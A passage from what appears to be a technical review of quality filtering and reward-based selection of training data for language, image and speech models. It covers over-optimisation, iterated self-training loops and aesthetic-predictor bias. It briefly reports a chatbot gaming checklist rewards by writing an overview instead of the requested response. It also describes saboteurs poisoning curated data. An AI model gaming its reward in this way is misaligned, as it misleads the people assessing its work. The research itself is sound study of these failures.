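Two extrapolations gave similar results, one based on a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and the other on four passes through the data. Both rely on samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full pool, and both predict only when raw text would overtake RefinedWeb, which has no learned quality classifier. Nobody has estimated the corresponding point for a strict learned filter.

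#### Over-optimisation or missing data?

The experiment is better evidence that discarding data harms models than that over-optimisation does. Each filtered set was a subset of the unfiltered sample, so the filtered models were trained on the same pages many more times. The full *DataComp-LM* filter left only about 14 million tokens. Filters that only check for common English words also gave worse results than no filtering, and they have no learned quality score to over-optimise. When models were trained with little compute, repetition mattered less and filtered text gave better results.

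Mohri and colleagues checked whether extreme scarcity of data explained the *DataComp-LM* filter's poor performance. They enlarged its subset to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb subset contained, but large enough models trained on it still did worse than those trained on the unfiltered sample or on more loosely filtered data. This hints that narrow selection itself hurt performance. However, the enlarged set was still only about a seventh of the size of the unfiltered one, so the test can't separate the effect of selection from that of scarcity. Gao used 40 gigabytes of data at every setting, which makes his design better suited to studying over-optimisation, although he trained models at only one scale.

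An experiment with scrambled text made the value of extra text even clearer. The researchers added more web pages to the sample, with the words in each page shuffled. The 15-million-parameter model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without the scrambled pages. The exception was the largest addition, eight times the size of the original sample, where the larger model's loss was still falling when training stopped. Scrambled text has no grammar, but it still shows which words occur together. A large enough model can apparently learn from that while keeping scrambled and ordinary text separate. The researchers expect plausible false statements to do more damage because the model can't distinguish them from ordinary text.

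Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that, with suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass through a set ten times larger that contained it. This held at several computing budgets. The result is compatible with that of Mohri and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict it, because Fang and colleagues allowed only one pass through the larger set. Mohri and colleagues let their models go through the unfiltered text repeatedly, and with large samples it won only after several passes. A developer with only enough compute for one pass through the full set may well do better to repeat the best tenth.

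#### Does the best cut loosen with scale?

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose a filtering threshold for a 501-billion-parameter model. Its classifier divided English web text into twenty tiers of equal size. Training on the top three tiers worked best in small trial runs, but the top six worked best in the largest ones. The final run was much larger than any trial, so the company extended the trend and kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the text. Earlier rules had removed about two-thirds of the deduplicated English text, so the two stages together kept about 14%. Within the nine tiers, repeating high-scoring pages more often than low-scoring ones made training about 10% more efficient than treating all pages alike.

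Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend across model sizes and training lengths and found none that stood out from the noise. They note that a study by Mizrahi and colleagues did find one, but relied on extrapolation. Repetition may explain why their result differs from Reflection AI's. Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough fresh text, whereas Reflection AI fixed the amount of training and repeated the tiers it kept to fill it, so a stricter cut meant more repetition. If this explanation is right, large developers should loosen their filters mainly because good text runs out, and a developer with plenty of candidate text has less reason to do so. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying scale and repetition separately.

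### What loss and accuracy miss about naturalness

None of these experiments involved people reading what the models wrote. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which the experimenter checks which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability. The model writes nothing on these tests, so its score could rise by ten points while its prose became duller, more formal or more repetitive.

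Filtering doesn't always help with tasks that depend more on a feel for ordinary writing, such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. In the French experiments by Turki and colleagues, a standard filter that kept the top 10% raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 40.9% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 48.8% to 47.5%. In Spanish, the same kind of filter raised both. Together with Gao's finding that book-like text disappears, the French result suggests that a rising average can hide the loss of particular kinds of writing.

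Loss on a reference collection comes closer to measuring naturalness, because it includes the KL divergence between the reference and the model's distribution. By this measure, the U-shaped curves show that strict filtering made models less natural relative to the reference collection as a whole. But this form of the divergence detects missing kinds of text much better than odd additions. The curves are therefore evidence of lost variety, with little bearing on whether the models' style became strange. If a tenth of the reference became almost impossible for the model to produce, the loss could grow without limit. If the model instead wrote a tenth of its documents in a florid style that never appears in the reference, the loss would rise by only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats per document.

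The trusted examples may also be a poor standard for human writing. OpenOrca contains answers generated by a language model. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the instruction data used to train the *DataComp-LM* classifier is also synthetic. A strict threshold on this classifier selects web pages that resemble a chatbot's answers. People wrote many of those pages, but a model trained almost entirely on them will probably sound more like an assistant than the average writer does, even before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

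Pages that people rate highly don't necessarily make the best training data. *DataComp-LM* found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing text that raises benchmark scores. When Reflection AI had a strong language model rank about 100 pages by quality, the *DataComp-LM* classifier's ranking had a correlation of only 0.02 with the model's. This shows that a scorer can be good at raising benchmark scores but very poor at identifying pages that read well. Choosing well-written pages and training effectively don't always conflict, though, because Reflection AI's own classifier reached a correlation of 0.88 and also made training more efficient.

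Abandoning filters wouldn't guarantee natural writing either. In the scrambled-word experiment, adding scrambled pages totaling twice the sample's size lowered the 330-million-parameter model's average loss on ordinary web text, but the advantage disappeared when Mohri and colleagues looked only at the first token of each document. The model can't tell at the first token whether a document is scrambled, but once it has seen some normal text, it can continue in the same way. A model trained on raw web pages would probably also write well after a well-written prompt, but produce some spam and menus without a prompt.

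## What happens when a model is trained on its own highest-scoring outputs?

Developers usually filter web text once, because the pages already exist. But training a model on its own highest-scoring outputs changes the model, which then generates new outputs to filter. Each round can make whatever the scorer overrates more common. In theory, enough rounds with one fixed scorer remove almost all variety, but most experiments stop well before that point.

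### Generate, rank, fine-tune, repeat

Two 2023 papers, *RAFT* and the ReST paper, did much to establish rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a repeated loop. In each round of *RAFT*, the developer uses best-of-n to pick replies to 2,048 prompts, fine-tunes the chatbot on those replies, and starts the next round with the updated chatbot.

Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the filtered outputs. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that this minimises the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the model, which heavily penalises the model for missing outputs that the filter kept. Any loss of variety should therefore come mainly from the filter. In practice, the pool of outputs is finite, and the model can overfit to it, according to the same paper. The pool can also contain many copies of one output. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025),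 which treats best-of-n and top-fraction rules as versions of a single method, suggests that developers may have to remove duplicates to keep variety.

*RAFT* ran its loop on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot at three levels of strictness, until the reward stopped rising. The last column gives the number of different two-word sequences in the replies divided by the total number.

| Replies per prompt | Mean reward on new prompts | Distinct word pairs |
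|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.77 | 0.250 |
| n = 8 | 2.18 | 0.237 |
| n = 16 | 2.25 | 0.239 |
| n = 32 | 2.33 | 0.245 |

Stricter selection raised the reward without reducing variety, as measured by the share of distinct word pairs. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the chatbot's word choices are, affected variety more. With n fixed at 8, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased that share from 0.230 to 0.263 and lowered the reward by only 0.06 points. However, counting word pairs can't detect a chatbot that gives every answer the same structure in different words.

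*RAFT* also includes a rare human comparison of two levels of strictness. Across 100 prompts, people preferred the stricter chatbot's reply (n = 32) 40 times and the milder one's (n = 8) 24 times, and called the other 36 a tie. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so this is modest evidence that stricter selection helped.

This experiment provides little evidence about severe selection, because the chatbot learned much less from each round than an ideal learner would. With n = 8, training took 15 to 18 rounds. If the chatbot had reproduced each filtered set exactly, 15 rounds would have amounted to choosing the best of 35 trillion replies. But the final chatbot's mean reward was only 2.18, while the best-of-8 replies from the original chatbot averaged 2.91, so all the rounds together achieved less than one perfectly learned round would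 have. Part of the gap may come from testing the final chatbot on new prompts.

### Rising thresholds and human ratings

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested a related loop on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. In a Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each sentence, 100 in the German-to-English experiment. In an Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on every translation that scores above a threshold. Several Improve steps reuse the same pool with rising thresholds before the next Grow step. The thresholds range from 0.7 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.99 keeps every translation that scores above 0.99, whatever share of the pool that is.

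The scorer was Metric X, a learned metric that uses the source sentence and the translation but no reference translation. Mean scores for German-to-English translation rose steadily. The table gives them on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

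Human raters ranked the versions of ReST differently than the reward did. They scored translations from 0 to 6, and every version beat the model trained only on human translations. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that one Grow step is best for human ratings, even though further Grow steps keep raising the reward. The versions also differed in their training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a second Grow step. Still, the result fits the pattern of over-optimisation, with people instead of a gold scorer judging true quality.

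Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it was trained on. They found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score. Scores also varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower than among better ones, perhaps because the reward model had seen mostly good translations in training. This pattern is dangerous for a strict filter because, as the theory of scoring errors showed, the highest scores can then go to bad items with large errors.

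After three Improve steps, the researchers picked the best of 200 translations by the model for each sentence, and these reached the highest possible score, above that of the human reference translations. This matters for naturalness because a system that matched human translators perfectly would have the same average score as they do. A system with a higher average has moved away from human translation, though possibly in a direction that readers like.

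Reinforcement learning lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human translations, by nearly 8 points. Filtering with ReST left the score unchanged with a similar amount of training data.

Gulcehre and colleagues also varied strictness alone, keeping only translations that scored above a given percentile among translations of the same source sentence. Stricter percentiles gave higher rewards, but the gains shrank above the 90th. They report only reward for this test, so quality as judged by people could have levelled off or peaked earlier.

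### Two recent tests of strictness

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter chatbot write four replies to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of a language model rated every reply from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and deducted up to 0.15 points. If the three ratings roughly agreed, the filter kept a reply as a good example when all three were at least 7, and as a bad example when all three were at most 4. It kept 3.45% of the replies. About half of those were good examples, or just under 2% of all replies. Training then made the chatbot more likely to produce the good examples and less likely to produce the bad ones.

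The next table shows how the trained chatbots did on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model scores out of 10.

| Filter | Replies kept | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| One rating | 12,847 | 7.12 |
| Two ratings | 5,203 | 7.22 |
| Three ratings | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Three ratings and flaw deductions | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Scores rose at every step, and training on a random set of 1,871 replies gave only 7.10, so selection helped. But the original chatbot scored 7.41 before any training, and only the strictest filter beat that. More than half of the rise came in the last step, when a deduction of at most 0.15 points removed only 172 replies from the set. It is unclear why such a small change would matter so much, and the result needs repeating. A second chatbot scored slightly lower after the full method than before it, 7.80 against 7.85.

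When Yao and colleagues varied the rating thresholds, results were best with 3.45% of the pool kept and got worse near 1%. They attribute the fall to too few examples, which is plausible, since 1% of the pool is only about 540 replies. Because they didn't hold the amount of data fixed, the fall can't be attributed to over-optimisation.

They also measured the variety of the selected replies. When the whole pool was sorted into 200 clusters by meaning, the filtered set covered 184 clusters and a random set of the same size covered 187. Distinct word pairs fell from 0.842 in the full pool to 0.827 in the random set and 0.811 in the filtered one, so about half of the fall came from having fewer replies. The strict cut didn't collapse the variety of the training set. The chatbot's score on maths questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and one suspected cause is that the conciseness rating penalised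 long derivations. No people rated the outputs, and the variety figures describe the training data, not the chatbot's later outputs.

The other test comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). The researchers drew 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had a language model turn each one into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot wrote two replies to each instruction, and a much larger model scored both replies on every question. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose replies differed most on at least one question and trained the chatbot to prefer the higher-scoring reply. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the share of answers meeting every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. On InFoBench, a similar test, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%.

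They then varied how many pairs they discarded. When they discarded 20% or 40%, it made almost no difference whether they ranked pairs by the gap in overall score or by the largest gap on a single question. When they discarded 90%, performance on both tests fell sharply under either ranking.

This filter selected pairs by the difference in score between their two replies, so it would keep a mediocre reply paired with gibberish but drop a pair of excellent replies. A strict version therefore keeps the easiest comparisons, and the researchers conclude that training should also include some harder ones. The filter also left only about 13,000 pairs, so a shortage of data may have contributed to the result. The result is a good reason not to filter preference pairs too strictly, but it doesn't test a strict threshold on quality.

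In the checklist project's early experiments, the chatbot sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy many checklist items. The researchers reduced the problem by adding a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly and suit its tone.

### Why repeated selection removes variety

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens if this loop repeats indefinitely. In their motivating example, nobody filters the data deliberately. Users of the image generator Midjourney enlarge their favourite of the four images it produces for each prompt, and the enlarged images end up in a public dataset that later models can learn from.

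In their model, a selector sees n outputs and keeps one. The chance of keeping output x is proportional to e^(r(x)), where r is its score, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to n. We can call e^(r(x)) the weight of an output. If the next model reproduces the kept outputs exactly, and n is large, then

p_next(x) = p_now(x) · weight(x) / (average weight under p_now)

Each round makes outputs with above-average weight more common and the rest rarer. After t rounds, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(t·r(x)). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t has the same solution, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. When n is small, each round changes the distribution less, because no output can become more than n times as common in that round.

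The average weight rises in every round, and a short calculation shows by how much. Under the new distribution, the average weight is the old average of weight² divided by the old average of weight. Since the average of weight² equals the variance plus the square of the average,

new average weight = old average weight + (variance of weight / old average weight)

A model improves quickly when its outputs vary in score, and not at all when they all score the same. If scores have an upper limit, the gains can't continue forever, so the variance must shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance also shrinks to zero with a finite n, and that the average score approaches the highest the original model could reach. In the end only the outputs tied for that score remain, in their original proportions. A learned reward model gives nearly every output a slightly different score,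 so very few outputs tie and little variety survives.

Suppose a chatbot writes three kinds of reply. Weak replies have weight 1, good ones weight 2 and florid ones weight 4. People want only the good ones.

| Round | Weak | Good | Florid | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 28% | 40% | 32% | 2.36 |
| 3 | 12% | 34% | 54% | 2.97 |

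For the first two rounds, selection improves the chatbot by people's standards as well as the scorer's. The replies also become more varied, and the three kinds are closest to equally common after round 2. In round 3 the share of good replies starts to fall, and by round 10 florid replies make up 99.5% of the output. The average weight rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

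Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on small images of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 using an image classifier's scores. When the score was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. They also tried scoring images by the classifier's confidence in its best guess. This score wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and these gradually crowded out the rest. The experiments measured class proportions and reward, but did not assess whether the images looked natural.

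### When the scorer and the users disagree

The scorer in this theory defines what counts as good, so the theory alone can't show when true quality will fall. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, provide the missing piece. They imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model learns from them. A fraction φ of the selections then follows the saboteurs' preferences and the rest follows the genuine users'. With many candidates per selection, the update rule gives

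change in average user weight = (1 − φ) · V / U + φ · C / S

V is the variance of the users' weights, C is the covariance between the users' and saboteurs' weights, and U and S are the average user and saboteur weights. The first term is never negative. If C is also positive, the model keeps improving for users despite the sabotage. If C is negative, it can cancel or reverse the improvement, and user satisfaction may swing up and down instead of reaching its maximum.

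The same algebra covers an honest scorer with a systematic fault. Setting φ to 1 and replacing the users' weights with any measure of true quality gives

change in average true quality = covariance of true quality and scorer's weight / average scorer's weight

A round of selection improves true quality only if quality correlates positively with the score among the model's current outputs. In the three-kinds example, good replies gain share as long as their weight of 2 is above the average weight. The average starts at 1.40, so selection helps at first. After round 2 it is 2.36, and selection starts to remove good replies. The scorer hasn't changed, but the earlier rounds removed the weak replies, so its preference for good replies over weak ones no longer helps.

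A scorer that agreed well with people on the first pool can therefore mislead on the third. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest having people rate some of the newest outputs between Grow steps and retraining the reward model on those ratings, but they didn't test this.

### Mixing in real data

Developers can slow the loop by training each new model partly on real data. Each round then brings back some of what the filter removed, which prevents collapse. If half of every training set in the three-kinds example comes from the original mix, florid replies make up 19% of the output after three rounds instead of 54%. The output eventually settles at about 31% florid, 45% weak and 23% good replies.

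Real data don't prevent over-optimisation, however. The share of good replies rises from 25% to a peak of 32% in round 2, but ends slightly below 25%. The real data limit how far the scorer can shift the model's outputs, but don't change the direction of the shift. Wei and Zhang similarly find that real data alone are not enough to defend against sabotage.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data, however many rounds follow, if selected outputs make up less than 1/n of each training set, where n is the number of candidates per selection. With four candidates, the limit is 25%. The model then stays within 0.41 nats of the real data if the share is 10%, and within 1.39 nats if it is 20%. Average weight still ends up higher than in the real data. The loop can also be stable above these limits, as it is in the example with half real data.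 In the image experiment, training on two-thirds real data kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

Real data can stop the model from drifting only if it bypasses the filter. ReST keeps human translations in its pool for this purpose, but they also have to pass the threshold. As the threshold rises, the human translations that remain are increasingly the ones that Metric X scores highly.

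### Alternating between conflicting scorers

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that a model trained only on its own selected outputs can keep its variety if the selection switches randomly between two conflicting scorers. For each selection, the developer uses the first scorer with probability s and the second with probability 1 − s. Under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture of the two scorers' favourites, and the first scorer's favourites make up roughly a share s of it.

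The mixture is stable because selection easily restores a type of output that has become rare. If the type that the first scorer rates highest falls to 10% of the outputs, a large batch of candidates still includes some, and selecting with that scorer picks almost only those. Their share of the next training set then returns to about s. Averaging the two scores wouldn't keep the mixture stable, because the average is a single fixed score and the model would collapse onto whatever maximised it.

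The proof needs four main assumptions:

- Scores are bounded, and the update follows the rule for many candidates.
- The outputs that one scorer rates close to its maximum don't overlap with the other scorer's, and the original model produces some of both.
- Outputs that neither scorer rates close to its maximum lose share in every round.
- Each scorer gives low scores to the other's favourites.

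The result weakens gradually as the last assumption fails. If each scorer gives the other's favourites at most a fraction κ of the weight it gives its own, and the shares settle, the first scorer's favourites end up with a share between (s − κ)/(1 − κ) and s/(1 − κ). When s = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, that share is between 44% and 56%. When κ rises to 0.5, the range is 0% to 100%, so the theorem no longer rules out collapse.

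The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy for text. Compromise replies that both scorers rate fairly highly could displace the others, contrary to the third. Two scorers that both overrate long answers have overlapping favourites, so alternating between them doesn't prevent replies from growing ever longer. Even when every assumption holds, the model keeps only outputs that at least one scorer rates near its maximum. The result is a good reason to use scorers that favour different outputs, but two narrow styles in a fixed proportion could still sound unnatural.

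### Tasks with checkable answers

Training a model on its own outputs is much more promising when a program can check each one. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applies a simplified version of ReST to maths problems and programming tasks. The model writes several solutions, a program scores each one 1 or 0, and the model trains on those that pass. Because there are only two scores, the developer can't make the filter stricter by raising a threshold.

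Repeated filtering is also less risky with a checker than with a reward model. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are correct. Keeping only these moves the distribution by ln 5, or 1.6 nats. If the model then reproduced the filtered set exactly, all its new solutions would pass, and a second round would change nothing. With a reward model, three rounds that each keep the top 20% would move the distribution by 4.8 nats, because there is always a top fifth to keep. Real models don't learn the filtered set perfectly, so further rounds with a checker can still help, but the target distribution stays the same. The checker treats all correct solutions equally, so in the ideal case short and long ones keep their original proportions.

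A checker that tests only the final answer will still pass some bad solutions. If 18% of solutions are sound and another 2% reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, a tenth of the filtered set is faulty. If the model learns the filtered set exactly, that share stays at a tenth however often the developer repeats the filter. In the earlier example, by contrast, florid replies went from 5% to more than half in three rounds. Variety can still suffer, because hard problems produce fewer correct solutions, as *DART-Math* found, and a finite pool may contain no examples of a rare but valid approach. This method doesn't work for most judgements about style, because no program can check whether a story or an apology sounds natural.

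## What do quality filters do to generated images and speech?

Generated images and speech can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers often filter the training data with models that predict people's ratings. For images, the best evidence is about which images the filters keep and remove. For speech, researchers have also filtered the data at several thresholds and asked people to rate how natural the resulting voices sound.

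### How an aesthetic predictor chooses training images

An aesthetic predictor is a scorer that estimates how much people would like an image. The best-known one comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes large open datasets of web images. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains how it works. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, first converts an image x into an embedding e(x) that describes its content and style. The predictor then calculates a weighted sum:

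score(x) = w · e(x) + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is close to the rating from 1 to 10 that people would give the image. Schuhmann also tried more flexible models, and some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he preferred the images that the weighted sum ranked highest. A weighted sum gives each feature in the embedding the same weight in every image. If softness adds half a point to a portrait, it also adds half a point to a street scene, unless CLIP represents the two kinds of softness differently.

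Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B, a dataset collected from the web, and published subsets at several thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from his counts.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Pass rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% | 6.7 |
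| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% | 8.2 |

Raising the score threshold from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images that passed at 5. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, trained its first version on images scoring at least 5, a fairly mild cut. The strictest subset shifts the distribution about as far as picking the highest-scoring image from every 10,000 would.

### What passes the filter

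*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the LAION predictor on three datasets: the 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopaedia of mostly modern Western art. The paper focuses on a threshold of 6.5, the cutoff for the strictest LAION subset, because researchers often use that subset to fine-tune image generators.

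For the web images, they compared captions using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log(share of kept captions containing a word / share of all captions containing it)

A positive value means that the filter makes the word more common. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms tested and appeared in 15,706 captions in the strictest subset. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to pass than average, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to. Captions are a rough guide to what images show, because a search for "white", for example, finds colours as well as people. Stricter filtering also concentrated the sources, with the 25 most common websites supplying 36% of the images at the 4.5 threshold and 52% at 6.5. More of the images came from sites where independent artists and photographers show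 their work.

The art collections have labels for medium, subject and style, which makes the results easier to interpret.

| Type of art | Images | Score of 6 or more | Score of 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum: European paintings | 2,289 | 21% | 35 images |
| Museum: Asian art | 30,597 | 4% | 60 images |
| Museum: Islamic art | 13,054 | 0.1% | none |
| Museum: European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 0.03% | 1 image |
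| Museum: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 0.02% | none |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 4,602 | 47% | 539 images |
| WikiArt: portraits | 14,112 | 40% | 693 images |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | none | none |

Only 177 museum images scored at least 6.5, and 55 of them were by Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, passed the same threshold, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, another painter of street scenes, account for less than 0.5% of the WikiArt images but about 16% of those that passed.

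Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art. The museum figures support this only in part, because the predictor also gives low scores to photographs of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts scored no higher than Islamic art. Nothing in the museum's African, Oceanian and ancient American collection scored 6 or more, but that collection probably contains many objects too. It is much clearer that the predictor favours realistic pictures over abstract ones, because this pattern also appears among paintings.

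The ratings used for training help explain these results. About 60% of the rated images are photographs from a single English-language contest website. Another 34% are AI-generated, with an average of 1.2 ratings each, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings. Contest entrants submitted photographs on set themes, and those on themes such as fear tended to score lower. The predictor isn't given the theme, so it may learn to give frightening pictures low scores.

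Averaging the ratings also penalises images that divide opinion. If half the raters give an image 10 and the other half give it 2, its average is 6. With a threshold of 6.5, a predictor that matched the average would reject this image but accept one that everyone rates 7. In the contest data, the images that people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional.

The audit tested the filter but did not test any generators trained on the images it selected. Its strongest results also come from thresholds well above the 5 used for Stable Diffusion's training data. None of WikiArt's abstract paintings passed a threshold of 6, but nearly half would pass 5, since their median score was 4.94. A threshold of 5 would still favour cityscapes, whose median was 5.97, but would leave many abstract paintings in the training set.

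### Krea's account of the "AI look"

AI-generated images often have waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds. Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, partly blames aesthetic filters. In a 2025 post, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), the company described the LAION predictor as strongly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Krea thinks such scorers are useful for removing bad images but harmful for finding the best ones. The audit supports the claim about women but didn't measure blur, softness or brightness.

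Krea also blames training one model on everyone's combined preferences. It gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A model could satisfy either user, but one trained on their combined ratings may please neither.

Krea wanted its first image model, Krea 1, to avoid soft textures, excessive contrast and boring compositions, according to the announcement quoted in Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*. Krea then worked with Black Forest Labs (BFL), another developer of image models, on an open version designed to have a distinctive style. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that this version did better than earlier open models when people compared images, but gives no figures.

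Krea (2026) released the weights of its next model, Krea 2, on June 22, 2026. In a product description, Krea says that most image models follow complex prompts well but tend towards a polished, safe style. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, describe several changes to the training data:

- They use aesthetic and quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, and don't show high-scoring images more often. They argue that a conventional filter may reject motion blur or softness that an artist intended.
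- They keep some undesirable images if the captions describe them accurately, because a model that has learned what a fault looks like can later learn to avoid it.
- They remove AI-generated images from the first stage of training. Even a small proportion biased the model's outputs, apparently because such images are easier to learn.

Krea, a model developer, offers a plausible explanation but no controlled test of it. Such a test would involve training the same model on mildly and strictly filtered images and asking people to compare the results. Krea 2 also has a new architecture, a hand-picked set of attractive images for fine-tuning, and a final stage of reinforcement learning based mainly on an aesthetic reward model. If its images are more varied, the milder filter may be only part of the reason.

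### Filtering or reward training?

Reinforcement learning with an aesthetic reward can make images glossier even when the training data is unfiltered. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Position* by asking image generators for deliberately unattractive pictures. A language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to ask for two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, darkness or an unhappy mood. Ten generators then each made one image from every original caption and one from every rewritten caption.

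The next table compares versions of two generators. Guo and colleagues scored both images with HPSv3, a reward model for images, using the original caption each time. A large drop in score means the generator made a much less attractive picture when asked to.

| Generator | Additional training | Change in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | None | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | Rewards for attractiveness and for matching the prompt | −1.1 |
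| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | −5.2 |
| Same model, GenEval version | Reward for following prompts | −4.9 |
| Same model, PickScore version | Reward from a model of people's preferences | −2.8 |

DanceFlux is Flux Dev with additional training, so the difference between them must come from that training, not from how the original data was filtered. For about 64% of prompts, DanceFlux's deliberately unattractive image matched the request no better than its ordinary one, as rated by a language model. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is weaker. Training with PickScore made its images more attractive, as measured by HPSv3, but the language model's ratings showed no clear drop in how often they matched the request.

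A version of Flux that Krea trained to its own team's taste did best in the Flux family, with a drop of 4.4. This is some independent support for Krea's approach, but Krea's model started from a rawer version of Flux than Flux Dev, so the better result could come from either the starting point or the training.

Guo and colleagues also tested reward models directly by giving them the rewritten caption and both images. HPSv3 picked the image that matched the caption only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for an older version (HPSv2.1) and 85% for PickScore. CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well an image matches a text and were not trained on preferences, were right 91% and 97% of the time. The unattractive image was usually the right answer, so the test mainly measures bias against such images. A language model provided the correct answers, and its judgements agreed closely with people's in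 a separate check. In another test, on negative emotions, HPSv3 again showed the strongest bias of the reward models, and DanceFlux showed the strongest of the generators.

The same reward models also gave many real artworks low scores. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a 5.2, while attractive AI-generated images typically get 10 to 15. A data filter using HPSv3 would probably discard many unsettling images even if their captions described them perfectly, but Guo and colleagues didn't test such a filter.

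Lee and colleagues saw reward training reduce variety in another part of Krea's system. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones, rewarding it for the quality of the resulting images. To keep it from settling on a single style, they added a reward for variety within each group of images. When they reduced the weight of this reward too far, variety quickly collapsed. They don't report any measurements, so this is a useful observation but not a full experiment.

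### Predicted listener ratings as a filter for speech

In a standard listening test, people rate speech from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Developers can't run listening tests on thousands of hours of recordings, so they use models that predict the MOS from the audio. *GSRM* (2026) traces these predictors from MOSNet in 2019 to UTMOSv2 in 2024 and criticises them for giving a score without explaining it. A low score could be due to background noise, a robotic voice or a bad microphone, and a filter treats all three the same way.

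Listeners' ratings are less reliable for very good speech. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) notes that these ratings are relative and bunch together near the top of the scale. Listeners tend to use the whole scale for whatever they hear in a test, so a clip may get a 4 among poor recordings and a 3 among excellent ones. A predictor trained on such ratings will therefore have trouble ranking the best clips, and a strict threshold depends on that ranking.

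#### Stricter subsets in Mandarin

*WenetSpeech4TTS* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, Interspeech 2024) reports a rare test in which people rated naturalness at several thresholds. The researchers started with Mandarin speech from YouTube and podcasts, removed background noise, and dropped clips with more than one speaker or an unreliable transcript, which left 12,800 hours. They scored each clip with DNSMOS, a model that predicts mean opinion scores (MOS), and used the scores to make three overlapping subsets.

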